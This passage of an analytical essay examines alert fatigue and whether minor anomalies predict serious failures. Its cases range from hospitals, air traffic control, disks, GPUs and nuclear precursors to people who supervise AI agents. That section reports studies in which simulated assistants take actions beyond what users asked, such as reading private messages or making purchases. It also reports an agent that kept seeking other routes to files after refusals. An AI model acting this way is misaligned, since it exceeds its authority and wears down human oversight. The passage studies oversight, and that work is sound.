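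In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied what people conclude when nothing bad happens. In one experiment, volunteers controlling a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone was given the same probability of damage. In another, people judged a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project had simply succeeded. These findings help explain why organisations raise thresholds or reclassify anomalies, since each harmless outcome makes the old limit look too strict.

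However, a near miss can be evidence of safety. The volunteers knew the probability of damage, so earlier good luck gave them no reason to lower their estimate. In a real plant nobody knows the probability, and coming through several near misses is some evidence that it is low, though people can easily overestimate how strong that evidence is. Even if each shuttle flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 without a loss would have been about 38%.

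### Nurses, doctors and security analysts

Hospital monitors sound alarms when readings such as heart rate or oxygen level leave a set range. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses for about 210 hours. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more of these unnecessary alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

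The cry-wolf effect predicts this pattern, but the researchers did not assign alarms to nurses at random. A busy shift could produce both more alarms and slower responses. A nurse who has just seen a restless child pull off a sensor may also have good reason to respond more slowly to the next alarm from the same bed. The study therefore provides good evidence that useless alarms and slow responses occur together at work, but weaker evidence that the useless alarms cause the slow responses.

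In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to study how they responded to software reminders about patients' care. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

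But the researchers found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians did not become less responsive to newly introduced alerts over time. If clinicians were simply wearing out, acceptance of the new alerts should have declined. The pattern fits better with clinicians learning that a repeated message seldom contains anything new, which is often true. A doctor who has already decided against a test gains nothing from a fourth reminder about it. However, a fourth alert about the same pump can come from a new measurement, and an operator who dismisses it like a repeated reminder will discard evidence.

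Analysts who watch company networks for intruders report much larger numbers. In a 2023 survey of 2,000 analysts, the security company Vectra AI found that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and the analysts could not deal with 67% of them. These are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra sells software meant to reduce the load.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21. Many of the alerts that staff called false positives were what the researchers term benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected the activity it was looking for, but the activity was legitimate. For example, an administrator who scans the company's own network for weaknesses would set off such an alert. Staff need local knowledge to recognise a harmless explanation, and they can come to assume one out of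 habit.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control seems a likely place to find the cry-wolf effect, because many of its conflict alerts are false. Software raises these alerts on the controller's display when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course in response and how long that took.

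Of the 497 alerts, 47% were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them later, and these facilities did not have more cases in which aircraft came too close. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts teach people to distrust true ones, "appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

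*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) had already reported something similar. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers compared 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with recordings of what controllers said to pilots.

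At the centres that handle aircraft between airports, controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts or 91% of the low-altitude warnings. These rates may not reflect severe alert fatigue, because none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get closer than the rules allow. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. Nearly a third of the conflict alerts at these centres were so brief that the controller had already dealt with the problem or it had resolved itself.

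Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance: they followed the software's rules correctly but gave the controller no useful information. The researchers warned that so many nuisance alerts could desensitise controllers and lead to poor responses to genuine ones. The two American studies are not entirely independent, because both covered five en route facilities and Wickens commented on the FAA's data analysis.

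*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) found a worse alert system and some sign of the cry-wolf effect. It examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers judged that only two were valid. In 229 cases, the software had failed to merge an aircraft's radar track with the position the aircraft was broadcasting, so it treated them as two aircraft and warned that they were about to collide.

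Of the 26 controllers who answered a survey, 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they simply suppressed it because there were so many. The alerts came less than once a day on average, which suggests that the controllers were reacting more to the near certainty that an alert was false than to the number of alerts, although the survey recorded only what they said they did. Diack and colleagues found no incident linked to a false or missed alert. The controllers had other alerts that were accurate and warned of conflicts earlier.

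### Why the controllers differ

The Illinois students slowed down a great deal and the American controllers apparently did not, but the share of false alerts cannot explain this difference. The students' aid gave 32 false alarms among 72 alerts, or 44%, close to the controllers' 47%.

A better explanation is that the air traffic controllers had another source of information. They watch the aircraft continuously and plan ahead, so the alert mostly confirms what they already know. If they find most conflicts themselves, an unreliable alert does little harm. The students could also see the gauge, but reading it took effort and drew their attention away from the joystick. A nurse in the corridor may not know that a patient's condition has changed until the monitor sounds. The train controllers at Fort Totten also lacked a separate source of information, because they relied on the same track circuits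 whose alarms they had learned to ignore.

The kind of false alert may matter too. When two aircraft are converging and one turns away at the last moment, the alert is false, but it doesn't necessarily damage the controller's trust because the controller can see why the software raised it. An alert about an aircraft and its own duplicate, however, gives the controller no reason to take the next alert seriously unless that one looks different.

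Controllers also have more to lose by ignoring an alert. A collision can kill hundreds of people, and the controller responsible will have to account for it, while the students stood to lose part of a bonus. These higher stakes probably contribute to the difference in how the two groups respond, but they cannot fully explain it, because a patient may also die when a nurse ignores a true alarm.

Workload is a weaker explanation. The students did two tasks at once, but controllers are busy too, and Ancker's clinicians showed no effect of workload alone.

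The results may conflict partly because the researchers measured responses differently. False alarms delayed the students by about 1.3 seconds. Radar typically updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds, according to Diack and colleagues, so radar tracks could easily hide a delay of that size. They also cannot show whether a controller glanced at an alert and dismissed it. The American studies are good evidence that false alerts did not lead to dangerous delays at those facilities, but they do not rule out a small loss of attention like the one in the laboratory. Five facilities are also too few to show reliably how responses change as the share of false alerts rises.

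### People who supervise AI agents

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command, delete a file or spend money. Responding to these requests is much like responding to alerts, since nearly all of them are harmless and approving one requires no further action. The difference is that the software usually makes these requests for a whole class of actions, whether or not anything is unusual.

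Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many users avoid the requests altogether. About half of those who run the agent from a command line have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

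New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and do so more often as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on another Anthropic study. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than trust in the agent.

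Anthropic also ran a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

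The fall from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence so far of a cry-wolf effect among people who supervise AI agents. It is not conclusive, because Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned how many requests each tester saw before the dangerous one. Testers who clicked quickly would have got through more requests in the same time, and they may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. Someone working on valuable code might read more closely, or might be in more of a hurry.

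Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with auto mode, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the test used one obvious danger per session, and an automated check may have less of an advantage when the danger depends on something only the user knows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

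Human judgement looked better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

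The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. Some approvals of unnecessary actions were probably not mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan's other two groups received fewer requests. In one, an automated reviewer sent participants only 10 of the 18 actions, including all seven excessive ones, and they approved 46.1% of those seven. The other group wrote rules in advance and received 10.9 requests on average. They approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them. These groups were not more careful than the people who saw all 18 actions, as they should have been if the number of requests were the main problem. Cutting the number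 of requests therefore does not automatically make people judge the rest better.

This comparison has limits. People in the group that wrote rules saw different requests depending on the rules they chose, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to that group to increase its size. People who approved every action spent only about 142 seconds in total on their decisions, which is far too short to show what happens over a working day.

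The two experiments also differ in how often something was wrong. In Yan's simulation, 7 of the 18 actions went too far, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Dangerous requests are presumably even rarer in ordinary use.

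Supervisors of AI agents also tend to lack the controllers' second source of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not give the user enough information to judge it (some reports involved both). A request usually shows the command but not its effects. Someone who approves a familiar-looking command to run a setup script is also approving whatever code the script contains. These reports have the same weakness as accident investigations, because people seldom report a careless approval that does no harm.

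An agent's requests can also form a pattern. After one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent kept trying other approaches, and the person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. A third attempt to reach the same files after two refusals is stronger evidence of a problem than the first attempt. Neither Yan nor Anthropic tested whether people notice such a pattern, but Edwards's poker-chip experiments suggest that people would give it too little weight.

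### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. An approval rate of 97% is consistent with this but cannot establish it alone, because the rate also depends on how many of the requests were harmful. Each row in the table below describes users who receive 1,000 requests and reject 30.

| Harmful requests | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Share of harmful requests caught |
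|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 21 | 90% |
| 10 | 1 | 29 | 10% |
| 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

Users in the third row miss nine out of ten harmful requests, yet they have the same approval rate as the perfect supervisors in the top row. For the same reason, the fact that controllers left 62% of conflict alerts unanswered did not mean they were neglecting their work.

In Yan's experiment, where the right answers were known, people who decided on every action approved about 73% of requests overall. But they approved 94% of the necessary actions and only 40% of the rest.

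An approval rate also hardly changes when supervision gets better or worse, if harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and two groups of users treat harmless requests the same way. If one group caught every dangerous request and the other caught 13.6% of them, their approval rates would differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. A company that monitored only the approval rate would not notice the difference in supervision.

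Changes in the rate over time are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, compared with the later 97%, so rejections fell from 7% to 3% of requests. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. The group of people still answering requests may also have changed, because Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative on 24 March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

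The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence that users read when they have something worth reading. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rate does not show that they would recognise a dangerous plan.

To find out how well people supervise an agent, a company needs to know which requests were harmful. Reviewers could grade a random sample of approved requests, but if one in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to read about 1,000 to find one. Planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, is much faster, but it measures only how people respond to the dangers the company thought to plant.

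## Do minor anomalies forecast serious failures?

An operator who dismisses an alert is assuming that no serious failure will follow. Accident investigations cannot show how often that assumption is correct, because they begin only after a failure. To find out, someone has to record every anomaly of a given kind, then track whether a serious failure follows. Companies that run many thousands of similar computer parts have done this.

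### Measuring a forecast

Suppose a company follows 10,000 pumps for a year, and 100 of them show a certain minor anomaly.

| | Failed later | Kept running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No anomaly | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 119 | 9,881 | 10,000 |

The relative risk is the failure rate with the anomaly divided by the rate without it, here 20% ÷ 1% = 20. Sensitivity, which engineers who build prediction software call recall, is the share of failures that came with a warning, here 20 of 119, or 17%. Positive predictive value, which they call precision, is the share of warnings that were followed by a failure, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Lead time is the time between the warning and the failure.

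Despite the high relative risk of 20, if the company replaced all 100 pumps that showed the anomaly, it would replace 80 unnecessarily and still have 99 failures. An investigator with files on only the 119 failures could calculate the sensitivity but not the relative risk or the precision, because the files would leave out the 80 pumps that showed the anomaly and kept running.

### Disk drives

Hard disks count their own minor errors through a monitoring system called SMART. For *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007) collected these counts from more than 100,000 drives at Google over nine months. They treated a drive as failed if technicians replaced it during a repair. The technicians did not use the SMART counts in the study to diagnose drives, so the counts could not have caused the replacements they seemed to predict.

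Four kinds of error stood out. A scan error means the drive found a problem while checking its surface in the background. A reallocation means it replaced a damaged patch with a spare one, and an offline reallocation is one prompted by a background check. A probational count is the number of patches the drive has flagged as possibly damaged but not yet replaced.

| First error of this kind | Share of drives with any | Risk of failure within 60 days, compared with drives that had none |
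|---|---|---|
| Scan error | Under 2% | 39 times |
| Offline reallocation | About 4% | Over 21 times |
| Probational count | About 2% | 16 times |
| Reallocation | About 9% | Over 14 times |

A single error raised the risk this much, and drives with several scan errors failed sooner still. Even so, a little over 70% of drives were still working eight months after their first scan error, as were about 85% after their first reallocation. Young drives that failed after a scan error tended to do so within a month, whereas older ones failed steadily over the whole eight months, so surviving the first month is a better sign for a young drive than for an old one.

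The bigger problem was that more than 56% of the failed drives had shown none of the four errors, so no method based on those errors alone could have predicted even half of the failures. When Pinheiro and colleagues added every other SMART count except temperature, 36% of failed drives still had no errors.

Even that improvement is partly illusory. One of the added counts, which records how often the drive lost its place on the disk, was above zero in more than 72% of all drives. If 72% of sound drives show a sign, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.4, even if every failing drive shows it. A sign found in only 2% of sound drives could have a ratio of up to 50.

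At moderate temperatures, hotter drives did not fail more often, although engineers had also expected them to. Pinheiro and colleagues concluded that SMART counts were unlikely to predict the failure of individual drives but could help a company plan for a large population of drives.

### Memory errors

Computer memory allows a closer comparison, because the minor anomaly and the serious failure can occur in the same part. Servers store extra bits that let them detect and repair small errors, and log each repair as a correctable error. If too many bits are wrong, the error is uncorrectable and usually shuts the machine down. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) examines both kinds of error in most of Google's servers over nearly two and a half years.

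A memory module was between 27 and more than 400 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month when it had a correctable one as in a month when it didn't, depending on the type of server. But on the two types with the largest increases, the probability was still only about 2%. The increases were so large because uncorrectable errors were very rare in months without correctable ones, with a probability of roughly 1 in 20,000 on the type with the largest increase.

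About 8.2% of modules had a correctable error in a given year and 0.22% had an uncorrectable one. Replacing every module after its first correctable error would therefore take at least 37 replacements for each uncorrectable error prevented, even if a correctable error preceded every uncorrectable one. Schroeder and colleagues tried to improve prediction with a statistical model that also considered the module's recent history, its type and errors elsewhere in the machine, but it was not significantly more accurate. They concluded that replacing modules because of correctable errors might be worthwhile only where downtime was very expensive.

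Between 65% and 80% of uncorrectable errors followed a correctable error in the same month, but only about 20% to 40% followed one in the previous month. A technician who reviewed the logs once a month would have missed many warnings that daily software checks could have caught.

Among modules with correctable errors, the worst fifth produced more than 94% of the total. The researchers took this and other patterns as evidence that most errors came from lasting physical defects rather than random events such as cosmic rays. A thousand logged errors may therefore be one bad memory cell read a thousand times, much like the repeated alerts from the pump's loose cable. The count still had some predictive value, since the risk of an uncorrectable error rose with the number of correctable ones.

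### Processors in AI clusters

Companies now train AI models on clusters of hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) that work in lockstep, so one faulty processor can stall the whole job. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict four kinds of fault in a cluster run by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Their software reads temperatures, power draw, error counts and other signals every minute. It also compares each processor with others doing the same job on the same machine, to help distinguish a fault from a heavy workload, which can make all of them run hot.

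The software raises an alert only when several of its recent risk scores are high, and then sends no more alerts about that fault for a set period. The researchers tuned it on earlier data and tested it on later data from 313 processors. An alert counted as correct if the fault followed within 48 hours, the window in which ByteDance's operators considered a warning useful.

| Fault | Precision | Recall | Median lead time (hours) |
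|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 63% | 80% | 23 |
| Failure to replace damaged memory rows | 61% | 42% | 22 |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 67% | 33% | 17 |
| Unexplained power error | 22% | 70% | 36 |

These percentages imply small counts. They fit a test with 57 faults, of which the software caught 32 while raising 40 false alarms. The 67% in the third row appears to be two correct alerts out of three. Precision across the whole cluster could be lower if faults were more common among the 313 processors than among the rest.

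The rule requiring several high scores was useful because it limited false alarms. Without it, recall for damaged memory rows rose from 42% to 69%, but precision fell from 61% to 29%. These results imply that the software would have caught seven more faults but raised 37 more false alarms. A rival method caught every case of too many uncorrected memory errors, but 95% of its alerts were false.

ByteDance deployed a version of the software for damaged memory rows and tuned it for precision, because each false alarm can require moving work to another machine and running tests. Sun and colleagues report that 80% of its consolidated alerts were confirmed within two days. Tuning for precision normally means missing more faults, so the 80% figure is not evidence that the software had become better at detecting them.

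A smaller study found no simple warning sign. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from a maker of cluster-management software, examined 751 measurements from a cluster of 504 processors. None stood out consistently before the ten failures it analysed. With so few failures, the study could easily have missed a useful signal or found a false one. If each measurement had a 5% chance of looking unusual before a given failure, about 38 would do so by luck, on average.

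Lablup also found that 3 of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a training job. This share may overstate how often trouble recurs in the same places, because some exclusions were precautions, and operators who distrust a machine may exclude it again without a new fault. The Google disk study avoided this kind of circularity because repair staff were not acting on the signals.

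### Precursors to a nuclear accident

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to count how many follow a given fault. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, instead estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. It calls an event a precursor if the estimate is high enough.

Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC, whose staff first screen out those that clearly carry little risk. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the combinations of failures that could damage the plant's core. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave the other equipment with its usual chance of failing, and recalculate the probability of core damage.

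For example, suppose a plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is broken. In a much simplified model, the core suffers damage only if the second generator fails (probability 0.05), a steam-driven cooling pump fails (0.01) and the crew does not restore power in time (0.1). The conditional core damage probability is then

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

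If the generator had been broken for three months without a power cut, the analysts would calculate how much this had increased the probability of core damage over that period. This figure is much smaller because it accounts for the probability of a power cut during that time.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* usually sets the cut-off for a precursor at a probability of 1 in a million. The cut-off can be higher for events such as a power cut or a reactor shutdown, depending on the plant. An important precursor has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and a significant one at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC's analysts put Davis-Besse, where a leak had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, at about 6 in 1,000 for the year before the damage was found.

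They could calculate that figure only because workers had found the cavity. A clogged air filter does not disable a cooling pump, so a model of this kind would have given the earlier signs almost no weight. The plant's owner later acknowledged that staff had noticed the signs but that "no collective significance was recognised", according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The programme does assess equipment faults together when they overlap in time, since the loss of one safety system may matter little while another is working. In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee wrongly closed a valve in one cooling system while its twin system was down for maintenance. Someone reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC judged the risk too low to classify the event as a precursor.

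*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows how few reports pass these tests. Of 165 event reports issued in 2024, NRC staff screened out 141 at the start, and nine of the remaining 24 turned out to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported. Some of the rejected events had begun with an ordinary alarm. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, a high bearing temperature on a cooling-water pump led plant staff to find oil leaks and a badly fitted nut, and they repaired the pump within days.

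There was no statistically significant trend in the number of precursors over the decade to 2024, and the total of 74 is the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began. Hunter takes the lack of an increase as a sign that safety management and oversight are working. But with about seven events a year, a statistical test could miss a moderate rise. Failures of backup diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the last three of those years, tying the record for any three-year period, yet the ten-year trend for these failures is not significant either.

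Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total estimated risk, so on average each contributes nearly 70 times as much as one of the other 72. Counting precursors would barely distinguish a decade with those two events from a decade without them.

These probabilities are estimates, and there are almost no outcomes to check them against, because no US commercial reactor has suffered serious core damage since Three Mile Island in 1979. The estimates would also omit any kind of failure that the model leaves out.

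### Heinrich's ratio and the common-cause dispute

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed a much simpler link in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

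Critics object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. A hypothetical refinery records 970 slips and 30 small gas leaks over ten years, and one slip and three leaks lead to serious accidents. If managers halve the slips, minor events fall by 48.5%, but the expected number of serious accidents falls only from 4 to 3.5. Halving the leaks would cut minor events by just 1.5% but reduce the expected number of serious accidents from 4 to 2.5.

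Defenders of a weaker version of Heinrich's idea reply that minor events are still informative when they share a cause with major ones. A small leak and an explosion may both start with a worn seal, and whether the gas ignites may be a matter of luck. On this view, a refinery should count leaks separately from slips and ignore the combined total.

Google's memory data illustrate both the objection and the reply. The table compares three server types, which Schroeder and colleagues label A, C and D.

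| Server type | Modules with a correctable error per year | Modules with an uncorrectable error per year | Ratio | Increase in risk of an uncorrectable error in a month with a correctable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.2% | 0.05% | 424 to 1 | 27 times |
| C | 3.7% | 0.28% | 13 to 1 | 193 times |
| D | 2.8% | 0.25% | 11 to 1 | 431 times |

The ratio of minor to serious errors varies widely, even for similar parts within one company. Type A had the most modules with minor errors and the fewest with serious ones, so a manager who ranked the servers by minor errors would have rated the safest ones as the riskiest. The researchers suspect that type A's stronger error-correcting code explains its low rate of uncorrectable errors. Within every type, however, a module with correctable errors was much more likely to have an uncorrectable one, so minor errors were still a good way to find the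 riskier modules of a given design.

In the disk study, Pinheiro and colleagues found that errors in data travelling between the drive and the computer were a sign of bad cables and connectors more than of bad drives. The drive's own monitoring system counts these errors, but adding them to a drive's error total would mix two faults, just as the refinery mixed slips with leaks.

### Airline near misses

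According to studies cited in The Enterprise's *BYU study*, crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Very few of these errors lead to accidents. By the arithmetic used for the disks, the likelihood ratio could not exceed about 1.5, even if every accident flight had included such an error. Knowing only that a crew made some error therefore barely helps predict an accident, though knowing the kind of error might help much more.

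*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined what airlines did with near-misses. Dillon and Tinsley had already shown in the laboratory that people tend to treat a lucky escape as a success. The new study compared each of 64 airlines with its own record at other times between 1990 and 2007, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result.

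Airlines' safety improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of serious danger. Madsen says in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that near misses considered benign "might be slipping through the cracks".

This result counts against the idea that all minor events are equally useful, at least as airlines were using them. The improvement after obvious near misses fits the common-cause reply, since correcting the cause of a near miss would hardly prevent accidents with unrelated causes. (Airlines may also simply have become more careful in general after a fright.)

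The lack of improvement after the other near misses is harder to interpret. These events may have had little in common with accidents, or they may have had the same causes but airlines failed to investigate them. Madsen and colleagues favour the second explanation and recommend that airlines learn from all near misses. But their study measured whether airlines improved, not whether an unremarkable near miss makes an accident more likely. To test that, researchers would need to track each kind of near miss separately and check whether the related kind of accident became more common where airlines had changed nothing.

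### How often would acting be wasted?

The small anomalies that best forecast failure in these studies were uncommon in healthy equipment and probably came from the same damage as the failure. Disk scan errors meet both criteria. High temperature is a less consistent sign. Moderate heat did little to predict failure in Google's disks, but temperature helped ByteDance's software when a processor stayed hot while its neighbours did not. Repetition was much more informative when it showed that a condition was persisting or getting worse than when one defect kept producing the same log entry.

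Even a good warning sign can lead to many unnecessary repairs. The last column below gives the break-even ratio of failure cost to repair cost. Above that ratio, acting on every warning saves money, assuming the repair always prevents the failure.

| Warning | Followed by failure | Wasted repairs | Break-even cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable memory error (server types C and D) | About 2% within the month | About 98% | 50 times the repair |
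| Unexplained power error predicted in a processor | 22% within 48 hours | 78% | 4.6 times |
| First scan error on a disk | Just under 30% within eight months | Just over 70% | 3.4 times |
| High temperature fault predicted in a processor | 63% within 48 hours | 37% | 1.6 times |
| Damaged memory rows, ByteDance's version in service | 80% within two days | 20% | 1.25 times |

The rows cover different periods, so they are not a fair ranking of the methods. A disk still running after eight months may fail in the ninth, in which case replacing it would have been early rather than pointless. Acting on warnings also makes them harder to judge. If technicians replace a worn part in time, it never fails, and a careless reader of the records would count the warning as a false alarm.

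Staff also usually have options besides replacing the part. They can copy the data off a suspect disk, move a training job to another processor or run a diagnostic test. If a test reliably finds the defect and costs a hundredth as much as an uncorrectable memory error, it is worth running after a correctable error even though 98% of the tests will find nothing urgent. More than half of Google's failed disks had shown none of the four strongest warning signs, so these responses would not have helped with them.

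## Tests of monitors that add up weak signals

A single scan error on a disk can be reason enough to act. In many systems no single reading is that informative, so a monitor has to combine several weak ones. Hospitals have done this for patients since the 1990s and have tested it in large trials. In 2026 several researchers published tests of similar monitors for AI agents and simulated robots, using drift they had created themselves.

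### A hospital early-warning score

Vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate often worsen for about 24 hours before a patient dies or needs intensive care. Staff sometimes miss these changes, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. According to the review *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems*, Morgan and colleagues introduced a paper chart in 1997 on which nurses scored each vital sign and added up the scores. The UK's Royal College of Physicians published its National Early Warning Score in 2012 and updated it in 2017. Hospitals across England use the update, NEWS2, for adults.

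The table scores a patient who is breathing ordinary air.

| Sign | Reading | Points | Readings that would score the maximum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 91% or less |
| Pulse | 100 | 1 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | 1 | 35.0°C or less |
| Systolic blood pressure | 120 | 0 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
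| Alertness | Alert | 0 | Newly confused or not fully alert |
| Total | | 5 | |

None of these readings is extreme, and a nurse could easily explain each one as harmless. But under NEWS2, a total of 5 calls for an urgent review by a clinician. A score of 3 on any one sign also calls for a review, so the system catches a single large deviation as well as several small ones. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes an Australian score that combines total and single-sign thresholds in the same way.

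Adding NEWS2 points resembles adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios in Wald's test, but experts chose the points from clinical experience instead of calculating them from data. The signs are also not independent, since a fever can speed up both the pulse and breathing.

NEWS2 adds up different signs at one moment, whereas CUSUM adds up one reading over time. Under NEWS2, a patient who scores 4 at every check for two days never reaches the threshold of 5. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* looked at alerts over time and found more than ten in a day mainly among patients who got worse and moved to intensive care. An oxygen alert combined with a heart-rate or breathing-rate alert was also at least twice as common in patients who deteriorated. The researchers already knew how each patient had fared, so a limit of ten alerts a day would still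 need testing on new patients.

Scores like these miss some patients. *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Wearable Remote Patient Monitoring Device* followed 217 high-risk patients who wore monitors, and the NEWS method gave an early warning for 16 of the 24 who deteriorated. With so few cases, the true early-warning rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model* reports that NEWS2 produces many false positives.

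Even so, hospitals have an advantage over the factory with the pump, because patient deterioration is fairly common. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* reports that 3% to 9% of patients deteriorate. Suppose 6% do, and a score flags 67% of them and an assumed 10% of the rest. About 30% of the flagged patients would then deteriorate, whereas only 4.5% of the pump's alerts were true.

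### Four hospital studies

A score helps a patient only if someone responds in time and has an effective treatment. Each study below changed a different part of this process.

| Study | What changed | Assignment | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT, 2005 | A new emergency team | Hospitals, at random | 23 hospitals | No significant difference in a combined count of deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned intensive care |
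| EPOCH, 2018 | A score for children, with a new chart and advice on care | Hospitals, at random | 21 hospitals, 144,539 discharges | No significant difference in deaths |
| Escobar and colleagues, 2020 | An automated score, nurses who reviewed its alerts and a response team | Hospitals at different dates, not at random | 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert level | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |
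| CONCERN, 2025 | A score based on nurses' record-keeping | Hospital units, at random | 74 units, 60,893 hospital stays | About 36% lower risk of death, about 25% higher risk of unplanned intensive care |

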